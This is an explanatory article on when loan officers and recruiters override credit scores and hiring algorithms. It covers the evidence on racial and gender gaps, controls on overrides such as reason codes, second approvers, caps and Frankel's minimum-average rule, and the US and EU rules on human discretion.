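Few people are likely to benefit from Fannie Mae dropping its 620 minimum credit score. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* predicted a negligible effect on approvals, because the software already assesses credit history without using the score. Borrowers who score below 620 have often missed payments, which count against them anyway. Lenders can also keep their own minimums, according to WTOP's *Fannie Mae Drops Minimum FICO Score Requirement* (2025).

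Lenders must still send Fannie Mae a credit score with most loans, and the score affects what the loan costs. They can use the classic FICO score or a competitor, VantageScore 4.0, but must use the same type for every borrower on a loan. Regulators have also approved a newer version, FICO 10T, which Fannie Mae doesn't yet accept.

Until August 2016, the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages for many borrowers with weak credit, required an underwriter to decide on applicants who had both a credit score below 620 and a debt-to-income ratio above 43%. It then let software approve them. According to *Manual Underwriting for Higher-Risk FHA Loans* (Brooks, 2019), the FHA again told lenders in March 2019 to manually underwrite applicants with low scores and high debts, to reduce its risk.

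Under that policy, people assess the kind of borrower that underwriters did worst with in the car-loan experiment. As with the car loans made during the pandemic, lower losses wouldn't show that the underwriters had chosen well, because manual review may just reduce lending to risky applicants.

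## Does discretion help or harm minority and women applicants?

Discretion can help or harm minority and women applicants, because a loan officer or recruiter can correct a score that misjudges a group or add a bias that the score doesn't have. In US mortgage lending, lenders' overrides slightly widen the gap in rejections between Black and White applicants, but most of the gap would remain if lenders always followed the software. In hiring, a job test did not change the share of minority workers at a large retailer, and recruiters at a Danish job site chose more women than an algorithm did.

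It helps to ask separately whether people override scores differently for different groups, whether the score is equally accurate for each group, and how acceptance rates change when people have less discretion. If a score overstates women's risk, for example, an officer who never overrides it treats men and women alike but rejects women who would have repaid.

### Do mortgage lenders override software differently by race?

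*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) compared software's recommendations with lenders' final decisions on nearly 9 million US mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. The software can't use an applicant's race or neighbourhood. The table shows the results per 1,000 applicants. Its two middle rows are calculated from the paper's rounded percentages, so each figure in those rows could be off by up to eight.

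| Per 1,000 applicants | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software didn't approve | 50 | 140 | 70 | 50 |
| Lender approved anyway (low-side overrides) | 25 | 55 | 30 | 15 |
| Lender rejected despite software's approval (high-side overrides) | 55 | 95 | 70 | 65 |
| Lender's total rejections | 80 | 180 | 110 | 100 |

Lenders approved about half of the White applicants whom the software hadn't approved, but about 39% of the Black applicants in that position. They also rejected about 11% of the Black applicants whom the software had approved, compared with 6% of the White ones. These differences don't prove bias, because Black applicants had lower credit scores on average and may have been closer to the cutoff.

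If lenders had always followed the software, they would have rejected fewer people in every group, but the gap between Black and White rejection rates would have fallen only from 9.1 percentage points to 8.5. Low-side overrides helped about 5.5% of all Black applicants and 2.5% of White ones, and a ban on overrides would have eliminated those approvals. Lenders also couldn't have avoided every high-side override, since they sometimes find that a home is worth less than expected or that they can't confirm an applicant's income.

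Among applicants with the same recommendation, lenders were still 4.3 percentage points more likely to reject Black applicants than White ones. The gap fell to 2.0 points when Bhutta and colleagues compared people at the same lender with similar credit scores, debts, down payments and incomes. In the same comparison, the gap with White applicants was 0.9 points for Hispanic applicants and 1.4 for Asian applicants. Munnell and colleagues' *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (1996) found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants in the early 1990s.

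The remaining 2 points may not all be bias. The software turned down Black applicants 1.5 points more often than White applicants with the same recorded traits. Since it can't use race, it must have used information missing from the researchers' data, such as savings. Lenders may have applied stricter standards than the software to the same information. But the software showed almost no such gap for Hispanic and Asian applicants, so this doesn't explain why lenders rejected them more often.

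Bhutta and colleagues also found that the unexplained gap for Black applicants averaged 0.7 points at the least strict third of large lenders and 3.8 points at the strictest third. They conclude that strict standards, applied to everyone, cause part of the gap. But bias could produce the same pattern. If two lenders each reject Black applicants a fifth more often than similar White applicants, the gap will be 1 point at the lender that rejects 5% of White applicants and 3 points at the one that rejects 15%.

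Some of the harm may come from officers helping some applicants more than others. Lenders often blamed the extra rejections on incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify. In a survey of people who got mortgages, Black borrowers were nearly 10 percentage points more likely than similar White borrowers to say that delays had forced them to redo paperwork. An officer who chases one applicant's missing payslip but lets another's file lapse is using discretion, even if she never overrides a score.

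### When lenders automate more of the process

The strongest evidence that less human involvement can help minority applicants comes from loans on which lenders had no credit risk to judge. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) examines the Paycheck Protection Program, which helped US businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. The government guaranteed the loans in full and based their size on each firm's payroll. Private lenders earned a fee for each loan and decided which applications to handle first when they had too many to process at once.

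Some small banks handed loan processing to a software company partway through the programme. Before the change, 4.4% of their loans went to Black-owned firms, and that share then rose by 6 percentage points relative to similar banks that hadn't automated. Part of the increase was due to fees rather than bias. At a fee of 5%, a bank earned $1,000 on a $20,000 loan and $10,000 on a $200,000 one, so a bank that processed applications by hand had reason to start with larger firms, which were less often Black-owned. After accounting for loan size, location and other traits of the firms, the increase was still 4.3 points.

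A more direct comparison comes from an online marketplace that sent about 280,000 applications to banks and online lenders almost at random, without letting applicants choose where theirs went. Conventional lenders were 3.9 percentage points (12.3%) less likely to lend to Black-owned firms than to similar firms with other owners. The more automated online lenders showed no gap. Black-owned firms sent to a conventional lender were also 5.8 percentage points more likely to end up with no loan from the programme, so many of the rejected firms didn't find a loan elsewhere.

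Because the lenders couldn't lose money on defaults, they had no financial reason to use race as a guide to risk. Howell and colleagues therefore think some of the gap reflects dislike of Black applicants, and they found that automation had a larger effect in areas with more racial hostility. They inferred most owners' race from names and locations. One of the researchers works for Ocrolus, which analyses financial documents for lenders and supplied some of the data.

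The software mostly checked documents and payrolls instead of scoring risk, so bank staff weren't overriding a score. On an ordinary business loan, an officer might learn something that helps predict whether a Black-owned firm will repay, and automation would lose that information. The study can't show how often that happens.

Automation also hasn't removed racial gaps from mortgage lending. In Bhutta and colleagues' data, the unexplained gap in rejections for Black applicants was about 1.9 points larger at online mortgage lenders than at other lenders. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, however, finds that automated underwriting in general was associated with smaller racial gaps in access but slightly larger gaps in cost.

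Minority borrowers can be charged more even when they never meet a loan officer. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022), Bartlett, Morse and colleagues studied mortgages with government-backed guarantees, which left lenders with little credit risk. Black and Latino borrowers paid higher interest rates than equally risky White borrowers. On loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gap was about as large at online lenders as at other lenders, although it was smaller at online lenders on some FHA loans. Software can produce such a gap without using race if it charges more to people who are less likely to compare offers.

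Bhutta and Hizmo dispute that these gaps show discrimination. In *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (2021), they found that White borrowers more often paid an upfront fee for a lower rate, which offset the difference in interest. In the 2018–19 data, Bhutta and colleagues found unexplained rate gaps worth only $1 to $2 a month on a $200,000 loan.

### Job tests and recruiting software

A hiring test can raise the quality of hires without reducing the share who are minorities. In *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (2008), Autor and Scarborough studied a national retailer whose 1,363 stores replaced informal screening with a test. Minority applicants scored lower on the test but made up about the same share of hires as before. Workers hired with the test stayed at least 10% longer, with similar gains among minority and other hires.

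For example, suppose 60 of 100 White applicants and 40 of 100 minority applicants would stay for a year. A manager who ignores race and judges 80% of applicants in each group correctly would shortlist 56 White and 44 minority applicants. A perfect test would shortlist 60 and 40, so minority applicants would lose four places. But if the manager expected minority applicants to leave sooner and held it against them, her shortlist might also have been 60 and 40. The test would then replace applicants who would leave with others from the same group who would stay, without changing the totals.

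Autor and Scarborough conclude that the stores' earlier screening had taken average differences between the groups into account. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and US law forbids it when an employer judges individuals by their race. The unchanged hiring rate therefore shows that the test didn't add to an existing disadvantage, but it isn't evidence that managers had been fair. A firm that had ignored such differences, or had made a special effort to hire minority workers, might hire fewer minority workers after introducing the same test.

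*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compares how women fare with recruiters and with an algorithm at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Its recruiters search a database of CVs, with names and photos hidden, and contact about 20 people for each vacancy. Since 2023, they have first seen a list of algorithm-recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. The study covers 58,765 vacancies over 27 months.

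The researchers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted. A ratio of 1 means the shares were equal, and a ratio of 0.8 means that recruiters contacted, for example, 8% of women and 10% of men.

| How the candidates were chosen | Ratio of women to men |
| --- | --- |
| Algorithm's top recommendations alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiter who skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
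| Recruiter who looked at them, then searched | 0.854 |

In the Danish study, recruiters chose more balanced groups than the algorithm did, as in Li and colleagues' simulations of interview selection. The Danish algorithm was trained partly on data from a period when recruiters could still see names and photos, so it may have copied their earlier preferences, in which case the recruiters were correcting a bias that came from past human decisions.

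The evidence that recruiters do even better with the algorithm's help is weaker. Kaya and Bogers give the difference as 0.063, but their averages imply 0.041. Recruiters also chose when to use the recommendations. On the vacancies where they did, the algorithm's own list had a ratio of 0.710, which implies roughly 0.68 on the others. Differences between the vacancies may therefore account for much of the recruiters' apparent improvement.

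The ratio also compares women with men across the whole database, whether or not they suit the vacancy. If Jobindex has many openings for electricians, recruiters will contact more men even if they treat every electrician alike. That can't fully explain the gap, because among people classed as electricians, recruiters contacted women at only 0.59 times the rate of men. But some of those women may have been less suitable for the jobs, and the study doesn't record who was hired.

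### Scores that say less about some applicants

Human review has more to offer when a score is poor at separating good applicants from bad ones within a group. In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), Blattner and Nelson found that US credit scores were less informative about default for minority and low-income applicants. This was mainly because many of these applicants have thin credit files, with few past loans or payments on record. Changing the scoring formula would have helped little.

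Suppose half the applicants in each of two groups have a 5% risk of default and half have a 25% risk. In the group with thick files, the score separates the two halves, and the lender approves the safer one. In the group with thin files, the score assigns everyone the average risk of 15%. That is above the 13.8% break-even rate from the earlier examples, so the lender rejects them all, including the half with a 5% risk.

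An officer who could identify the safer half from rent receipts or bank statements would earn the bank $510 on each loan to that half, or $255 per file reviewed. Noise doesn't always lead to rejection, though. If the average risk in the thin-file group were 12%, the bank would approve everyone in it, and an officer who reviewed the files more closely would reject some of them.

Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise would roughly halve the gap in mortgage approval rates. They didn't test whether loan officers can supply the missing information. But officers at the German savings banks used soft information mainly for customers without a credit history, where it should help most. A lender could also include rent payments in the score, which would help applicants even when an officer doesn't think to ask about them.

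### Why tests for discrimination disagree

A score can also be wrong about a group's average risk, and the error may favour a disadvantaged group. Whether a lender then appears to discriminate depends on what an auditor measures. Suppose a fully automated lender sets interest rates on one-year loans to earn 8% after defaults, and recovers nothing from borrowers who default. It correctly predicts that 5% of its group A borrowers will default. It predicts a default rate of 8% for group B, but the actual rate is 9%.

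| What the auditor compares | Group A | Group B | Group that seems worse treated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval rate | 80% | 60% | B |
| Interest rate | 13.7% | 17.4% | B |
| Decisions on applicants with the same recorded traits | Same | Same | Neither |
| Default rate | 5% | 9% | A |
| Lender's return | 8.0% | 6.8% | A |

Approval rates and interest rates may differ between groups because the groups differ in risk. Comparing people with the same recorded traits will never reveal a problem with software that ignores group membership, even if its predictions are wrong. Default rates can mislead too, because a riskier group would default more often even if the lender predicted its risk perfectly and set interest rates to match.

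Coots, Nyarko and colleagues (2025), in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, recommend comparing the returns a lender earns from each group. If the lender prices risk correctly, the returns should be about the same, and a higher return from one group suggests the lender overcharged it. They applied the test to 79,251 personal loans from a US online platform where software made every decision. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women returned 9.1%, and loans to men 8.3%. By this measure, the software favoured Black borrowers and men.

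The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers built their own from the same data. Their score underestimated Black borrowers' risk and overestimated women's. Adding race and gender to the model would correct both errors, raising women's approval rate by about 1.5 percentage points and lowering Black applicants' by about 3, but US law forbids it. The law also prevents a loan officer from approving a woman on the grounds that the model overestimates women's risk. The officer would need to find a fact about that applicant to justify the approval.

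These results come from one lender and rely on estimates of borrowers' race and gender based on their names and addresses. The test can also miss bias in who gets a loan. As Coots and colleagues point out, a lender could refuse some minority applicants at random, offer fair terms to the rest and earn equal returns from every group. An officer's biased high-side overrides could go undetected in the same way, because the applicants she wrongly rejects never get loans and so have no returns to measure.

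## How do firms and regulators limit overrides?

Firms can ask staff to explain an override, have a colleague approve it, restrict its size, limit how many each person makes, or ban overrides altogether. Stricter controls stop more bad overrides but also more good ones, and they give staff more reason to work around the rules. Banking rules on overrides mostly concern recording them and checking how they turn out. EU rules on automated decisions aim instead to make sure that someone has the power to overrule the software.

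### Written reasons and outcome tracking

The lightest control is to have a loan officer choose a reason from a list and add a note, and for the bank to check later how the loans performed. This discourages overrides she would be embarrassed to explain. The bank loses little information, although she may drop a good override because she can't put her impression into words. She may also choose whichever reason attracts the least attention. At the Swiss banks that Brown and colleagues studied, officers could give an explanation as vague as "bank-specific reasons". FICO's *Model Management Best Practices* advises lenders to eliminate codes such as "general" and "miscellaneous".

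Suppose two branches each receive 10,000 applications a year, and 4,000 at each branch score below the cutoff. For comparison, the bank lends to some low-scoring applicants chosen at random. It also approves a random half of the applicants its officers wanted to reject despite a passing score. The table shows the resulting override report, based on the earlier payoffs of $800 for a repaid loan and −$5,000 for a default.

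| | North branch | South branch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All overrides | 900 (9%) | 200 (2%) |
| Low-side overrides | 600 of 4,000 (15%) | 80 of 4,000 (2%) |
| Defaults on those loans | 60 (10%) | 13 (16%) |
| Default rate on random loans with similar scores | 16% | 16% |
| Profit on low-side overrides | +$132,000 | −$11,400 |
| High-side overrides, before the lottery | 300 of 6,000 (5%) | 120 of 6,000 (2%) |
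| Defaults among those approved by lottery | 33 of 150 (22%) | 5 of 60 (8%) |
| Default rate on ordinary loans with similar scores | 8% | 8% |

South's officers showed more restraint than North's, making fewer than a quarter as many overrides, but they chose worse on both sides of the cutoff. The low-scoring applicants they approved defaulted as often as low-scoring applicants chosen at random, and the bank made an average of $317 on each loan to someone they had wanted to reject. When North's officers had wanted to reject a borrower, the bank lost an average of $476 on the loan.

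South's low-side result could be bad luck, because with only 80 loans the true default rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 26%. The low override rate is not itself evidence of good judgement. Officers may not be looking for exceptions, or they may be changing the score's inputs instead of overriding it.

Reason codes can show which overrides are worth keeping. North's 600 low-side overrides might break down like this:

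| Reason | Loans | Defaults | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large deposit at the bank | 350 | 21 (6%) | +$158,200 |
| Documented one-off setback | 150 | 15 (10%) | +$33,000 |
| Other | 100 | 24 (24%) | −$59,200 |

The bank could add deposits to its model and stop accepting "other" as a reason for an override. Some officers would then relabel their weakest cases as one-off setbacks, so the bank would also need to check a sample of those files for supporting documents.

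When there are many high-side cases, FICO recommends approving a small portion of them to learn whether the rejections are justified.

### Approval by a second person

A second approver can stop an override that only the loan officer finds convincing. But the approver usually hasn't met the borrower, so he may reject a good override because he can't verify the reason for it. Officers may also inflate their proposals because they expect the approver to reduce them.

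Brown and colleagues examined 10,568 credit ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks. The rating system combined a firm's accounts and repayment history with the loan officer's answers to seven questions on matters such as management quality. It produced a rating from 1 to 8, which the loan officer could override. About 77% of ratings needed a credit officer's approval, and loan officers could tell in advance which ones would.

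When a rating needed approval, loan officers used their judgement to raise it by about 0.2 notches more than when it didn't, the equivalent of an extra notch for one client in five. For financially strong clients, whose ratings depended most on the seven questions, the inflation came mainly from the answers. Credit officers reversed about one in six overrides but barely reacted to favourable answers. Experienced loan officers relied more on the answers to inflate ratings, and less experienced ones relied more on overrides. Counting only overrides would therefore have missed much of the inflation.

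The review didn't seem to improve the ratings. At the two banks with data on defaults, clients whose ratings a loan officer had raised were less likely to default than others with similar accounts, whether or not the rating needed approval. Financially weak clients had an average default rate of 12.5%. Among those whose ratings needed no approval, a one-notch increase was associated with a default rate about 4 percentage points lower. The credit officers' corrections had no clear relationship with default and may have removed useful information along with the exaggeration.

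The evidence is limited because there were only 161 defaults, and a better rating can get a client easier terms, which may help it repay. Most of the banks required approval for nearly all ratings or almost none, so other differences between banks could explain some of the inflation. At the one bank that often required approval but also often did not, the estimated inflation was about half as large, and it was statistically indistinguishable from zero after accounting for officers' experience.

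Review may work better when loan officers have less information that the reviewer lacks. Brown and colleagues cite Tobias Berg's finding that internal risk management reduced credit risk in mortgage lending, where officers had less discretion.

### Limits on size and number

A bank can limit how far an officer may move a rating or how much she may lend to someone below the cutoff. This limits the damage from any one mistake, but it also blocks overrides based on the most important news. In the café example, the score implied a 20% default risk, and learning about the burst pipe lowered it to 6%. If the officer may reduce an estimate by only five percentage points, the café's estimate falls only to 15%, still above the break-even rate of 13.8%, and the bank loses a loan worth $452 on average.

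Under the same limit, she could lower the estimate for an applicant with a 17% risk to 12% and approve him just because she likes him. That loan would lose the bank $186 on average. Officers may also learn to ask for the maximum adjustment every time, or divide one large loan into two that each fall under the limit.

A cap on the number of overrides makes an officer save them for her clearest cases. In its 1997 guidance, the OCC told banks to set a policy on maximum override rates, though it acknowledged that a reasonable rate depends on the product.

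The number of good reasons to override a score varies from month to month, but a monthly cap on overrides stays the same. If a flood closes 40 sound businesses in April, an officer allowed five overrides a month can't help most of them. In a quiet month, she may treat the cap as an allowance and use the remaining overrides on weak cases. A cap also counts an override for an applicant one point below the cutoff the same as an override for one 80 points below it.

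### A minimum average test score

In *Selecting Applicants* (*Econometrica*, 2021), Frankel works out how a firm should restrict a hiring manager when it can't see what she learned in interviews or whom she personally favours. In his main model, the best rule lets her hire anyone she likes, as long as her hires' average test score is high enough.

For example, a recruiter might have to hire four people whose test scores average at least 70. If she wants someone who scored 50, the other three must average about 77. She can still hire an outstanding interviewee who tested badly, but she has to give up some favourites with middling scores. The further a hire's score falls below 70, the higher the others must score, so she will choose low scorers only when she strongly prefers them.

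In the model, the firm gains Q from hiring an applicant, and the manager gains Q + B, where B is her personal bias for or against that person. Neither observes Q directly. Both see the test score, but only the manager sees the interview and knows B. The firm can't tell whether she prefers a low scorer because of a good interview or because of bias, but it can set a higher minimum test score for managers whose biases are larger.

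The next table applies Frankel's formulas to invented figures. Stays average 110 days across all applicants, with a standard deviation of 50, and the firm hires one applicant in five. Test scores average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. The test and the interview each have a correlation of 0.45 with length of stay. The recruiters differ only in the typical size of their bias, measured in days of stay.

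| Typical bias | Average stay, highest test scores only | Average stay, free choice | Average stay, best minimum score | Best minimum average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 141 days | 150 days | 150 days | 60.8 |
| 18 days | 141 days | 144 days | 146 days | 62.1 |
| 37 days | 141 days | 135 days | 143 days | 63.1 |

The unbiased recruiter would choose an average of 60.8 anyway, so the rule doesn't change her decisions. The most biased recruiter does worse than the test when she chooses freely but better when she has to meet the minimum. A firm that considers only full discretion or none would take away her authority and lose the two days her interviews add.

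The firm may not know how biased a recruiter is. If she is equally likely to have either of the two biases in the table, the best minimum is about 62.7. Offering her a choice of minimums wouldn't reveal which bias she has, because she would pick the lowest either way.

When the firm doesn't know how well its recruiters judge applicants, it may gain by setting the minimum average test score low enough that some recruiters exceed it. A recruiter who knows she learns little from interviews, and who shares the firm's goals, will rely more on the test. Frankel proves that a minimum average is still the best rule here, but only under further conditions on how recruiters' information and biases vary.

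His results rely on several assumptions:

- The firm has a very large number of applicants and hires a fixed share of them.
- Quality, test scores, interview impressions and biases all follow normal distributions, and biases are unrelated to quality.
- The firm knows how well the test predicts quality.
- The manager learns from interviews at no cost, and her pay doesn't depend on whom she hires.

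The assumption of a large applicant pool may matter least. In simulations where the firm hired a third of a pool of 12 to 96 applicants, the rule still achieved much of its theoretical benefit. It did better than setting a separate acceptance rate for each range of scores, such as accepting 10% of applicants who scored 25 to 50 and half of those who scored above 75.

The rule's assumption that the number of hires is fixed matters more in lending. A loan officer who can vary how many loans she makes could reject applicants who barely passed, which would raise her average score and let her approve a friend with a low score without breaking the rule. The bank would therefore have to monitor those rejections, called high-side overrides, as well. The rule also assumes that she can't alter the scores.

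### Banning overrides

A ban on overrides stops well-informed ones as well as biased ones. In Frankel's model, the firm gains by giving a manager some choice if she has any useful private information and cares at all about quality. The best rule approaches a ban only as her information becomes worthless or her preferences become unrelated to quality.

But the model leaves out the cost of the recruiter's time. Under the best rule, the most biased recruiter in the table adds two days to the average stay, which may not justify the cost of the interviews. Banning overrides may then be better, unless the score stops working without the interviews or staff start altering its inputs.

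### Banking rules on recording overrides

In the EU, Article 172 of the Capital Requirements Regulation sets override rules for banks that use their own credit ratings to calculate how much capital they need. These banks must document when staff may override a rating's inputs or result, and who approves it. They must also analyse how the overridden loans perform, including the results for each person responsible. The regulation sets no maximum number of overrides.

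The Central Bank of Bahrain has similar requirements. The Central Bank of the UAE goes further by requiring risk managers to review business staff's overrides before they take effect. It also forbids banks from ignoring an approved model's results because they don't suit commercial expectations.

US regulators have moved towards less detailed guidance. On 17 April 2026, the three main federal banking agencies replaced the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) and its counterparts at the other two agencies. The OCC's 1997 advice on maximum override rates ended the same day.

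The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), contains no rules for overriding a score on an individual application. It recommends comparing a model's predictions with actual outcomes. If a model relies heavily on expert judgement, this comparison can also help a bank assess that judgement. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it doesn't cover generative AI.

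The guidance isn't binding, so examiners won't criticise a US bank just for departing from it. This gives banks more freedom than before to decide how to monitor overrides. Examiners can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

### Overrides and fair-lending examinations

US examiners also check overrides for signs of discrimination. The federal agencies' *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2009) list warning signs that include unclear rules on when staff may override a score, loan files that don't explain overrides, and relatively high override rates. If a lender approved 15% of White applicants below the cutoff but only 8% of similar Black applicants, examiners would probably ask it to explain the difference.

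In 1997 an OCC official warned that officers who ignored objective scores could break fair-lending rules without meaning to, according to American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models*. In July 2025 the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact, the unequal effect of a neutral policy. Unequal treatment is still illegal, however, and comparing how officers treat similar applicants is a test for it.

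US lenders must also tell rejected applicants the specific reasons, so an officer who rejects someone with a passing score on a gut feeling has no acceptable reason to give.

### EU rules that require a person to have discretion

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made by software alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It covers recruitment without human involvement and automatic refusals of online credit applications. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If a firm relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can contest the decision, give their side and ask for a person to intervene.

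A firm can't avoid the EU's rules on automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. EU data-protection authorities say the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

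The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including software that screens or evaluates job applicants and software that assesses people's creditworthiness, but not systems that score only companies. Developers must design the software so that the person overseeing it can disregard or reverse its result. Employers and lenders must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring and credit systems.

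The AI Act also requires that the people overseeing the software be made aware of the danger of relying on it too much. It has no matching requirement about overruling correct scores, a mistake that was common in the hiring studies.

A bank can follow both these rules and the banking rules on recording overrides. Suppose software refuses a café owner a personal loan, and she asks for a review. The GDPR gives her a right to that review, but not to a favourable answer. An employee with the authority to approve the loan reads the plumber's invoice, changes the decision and records why. The bank can then include the loan in its override report and see whether she repays.
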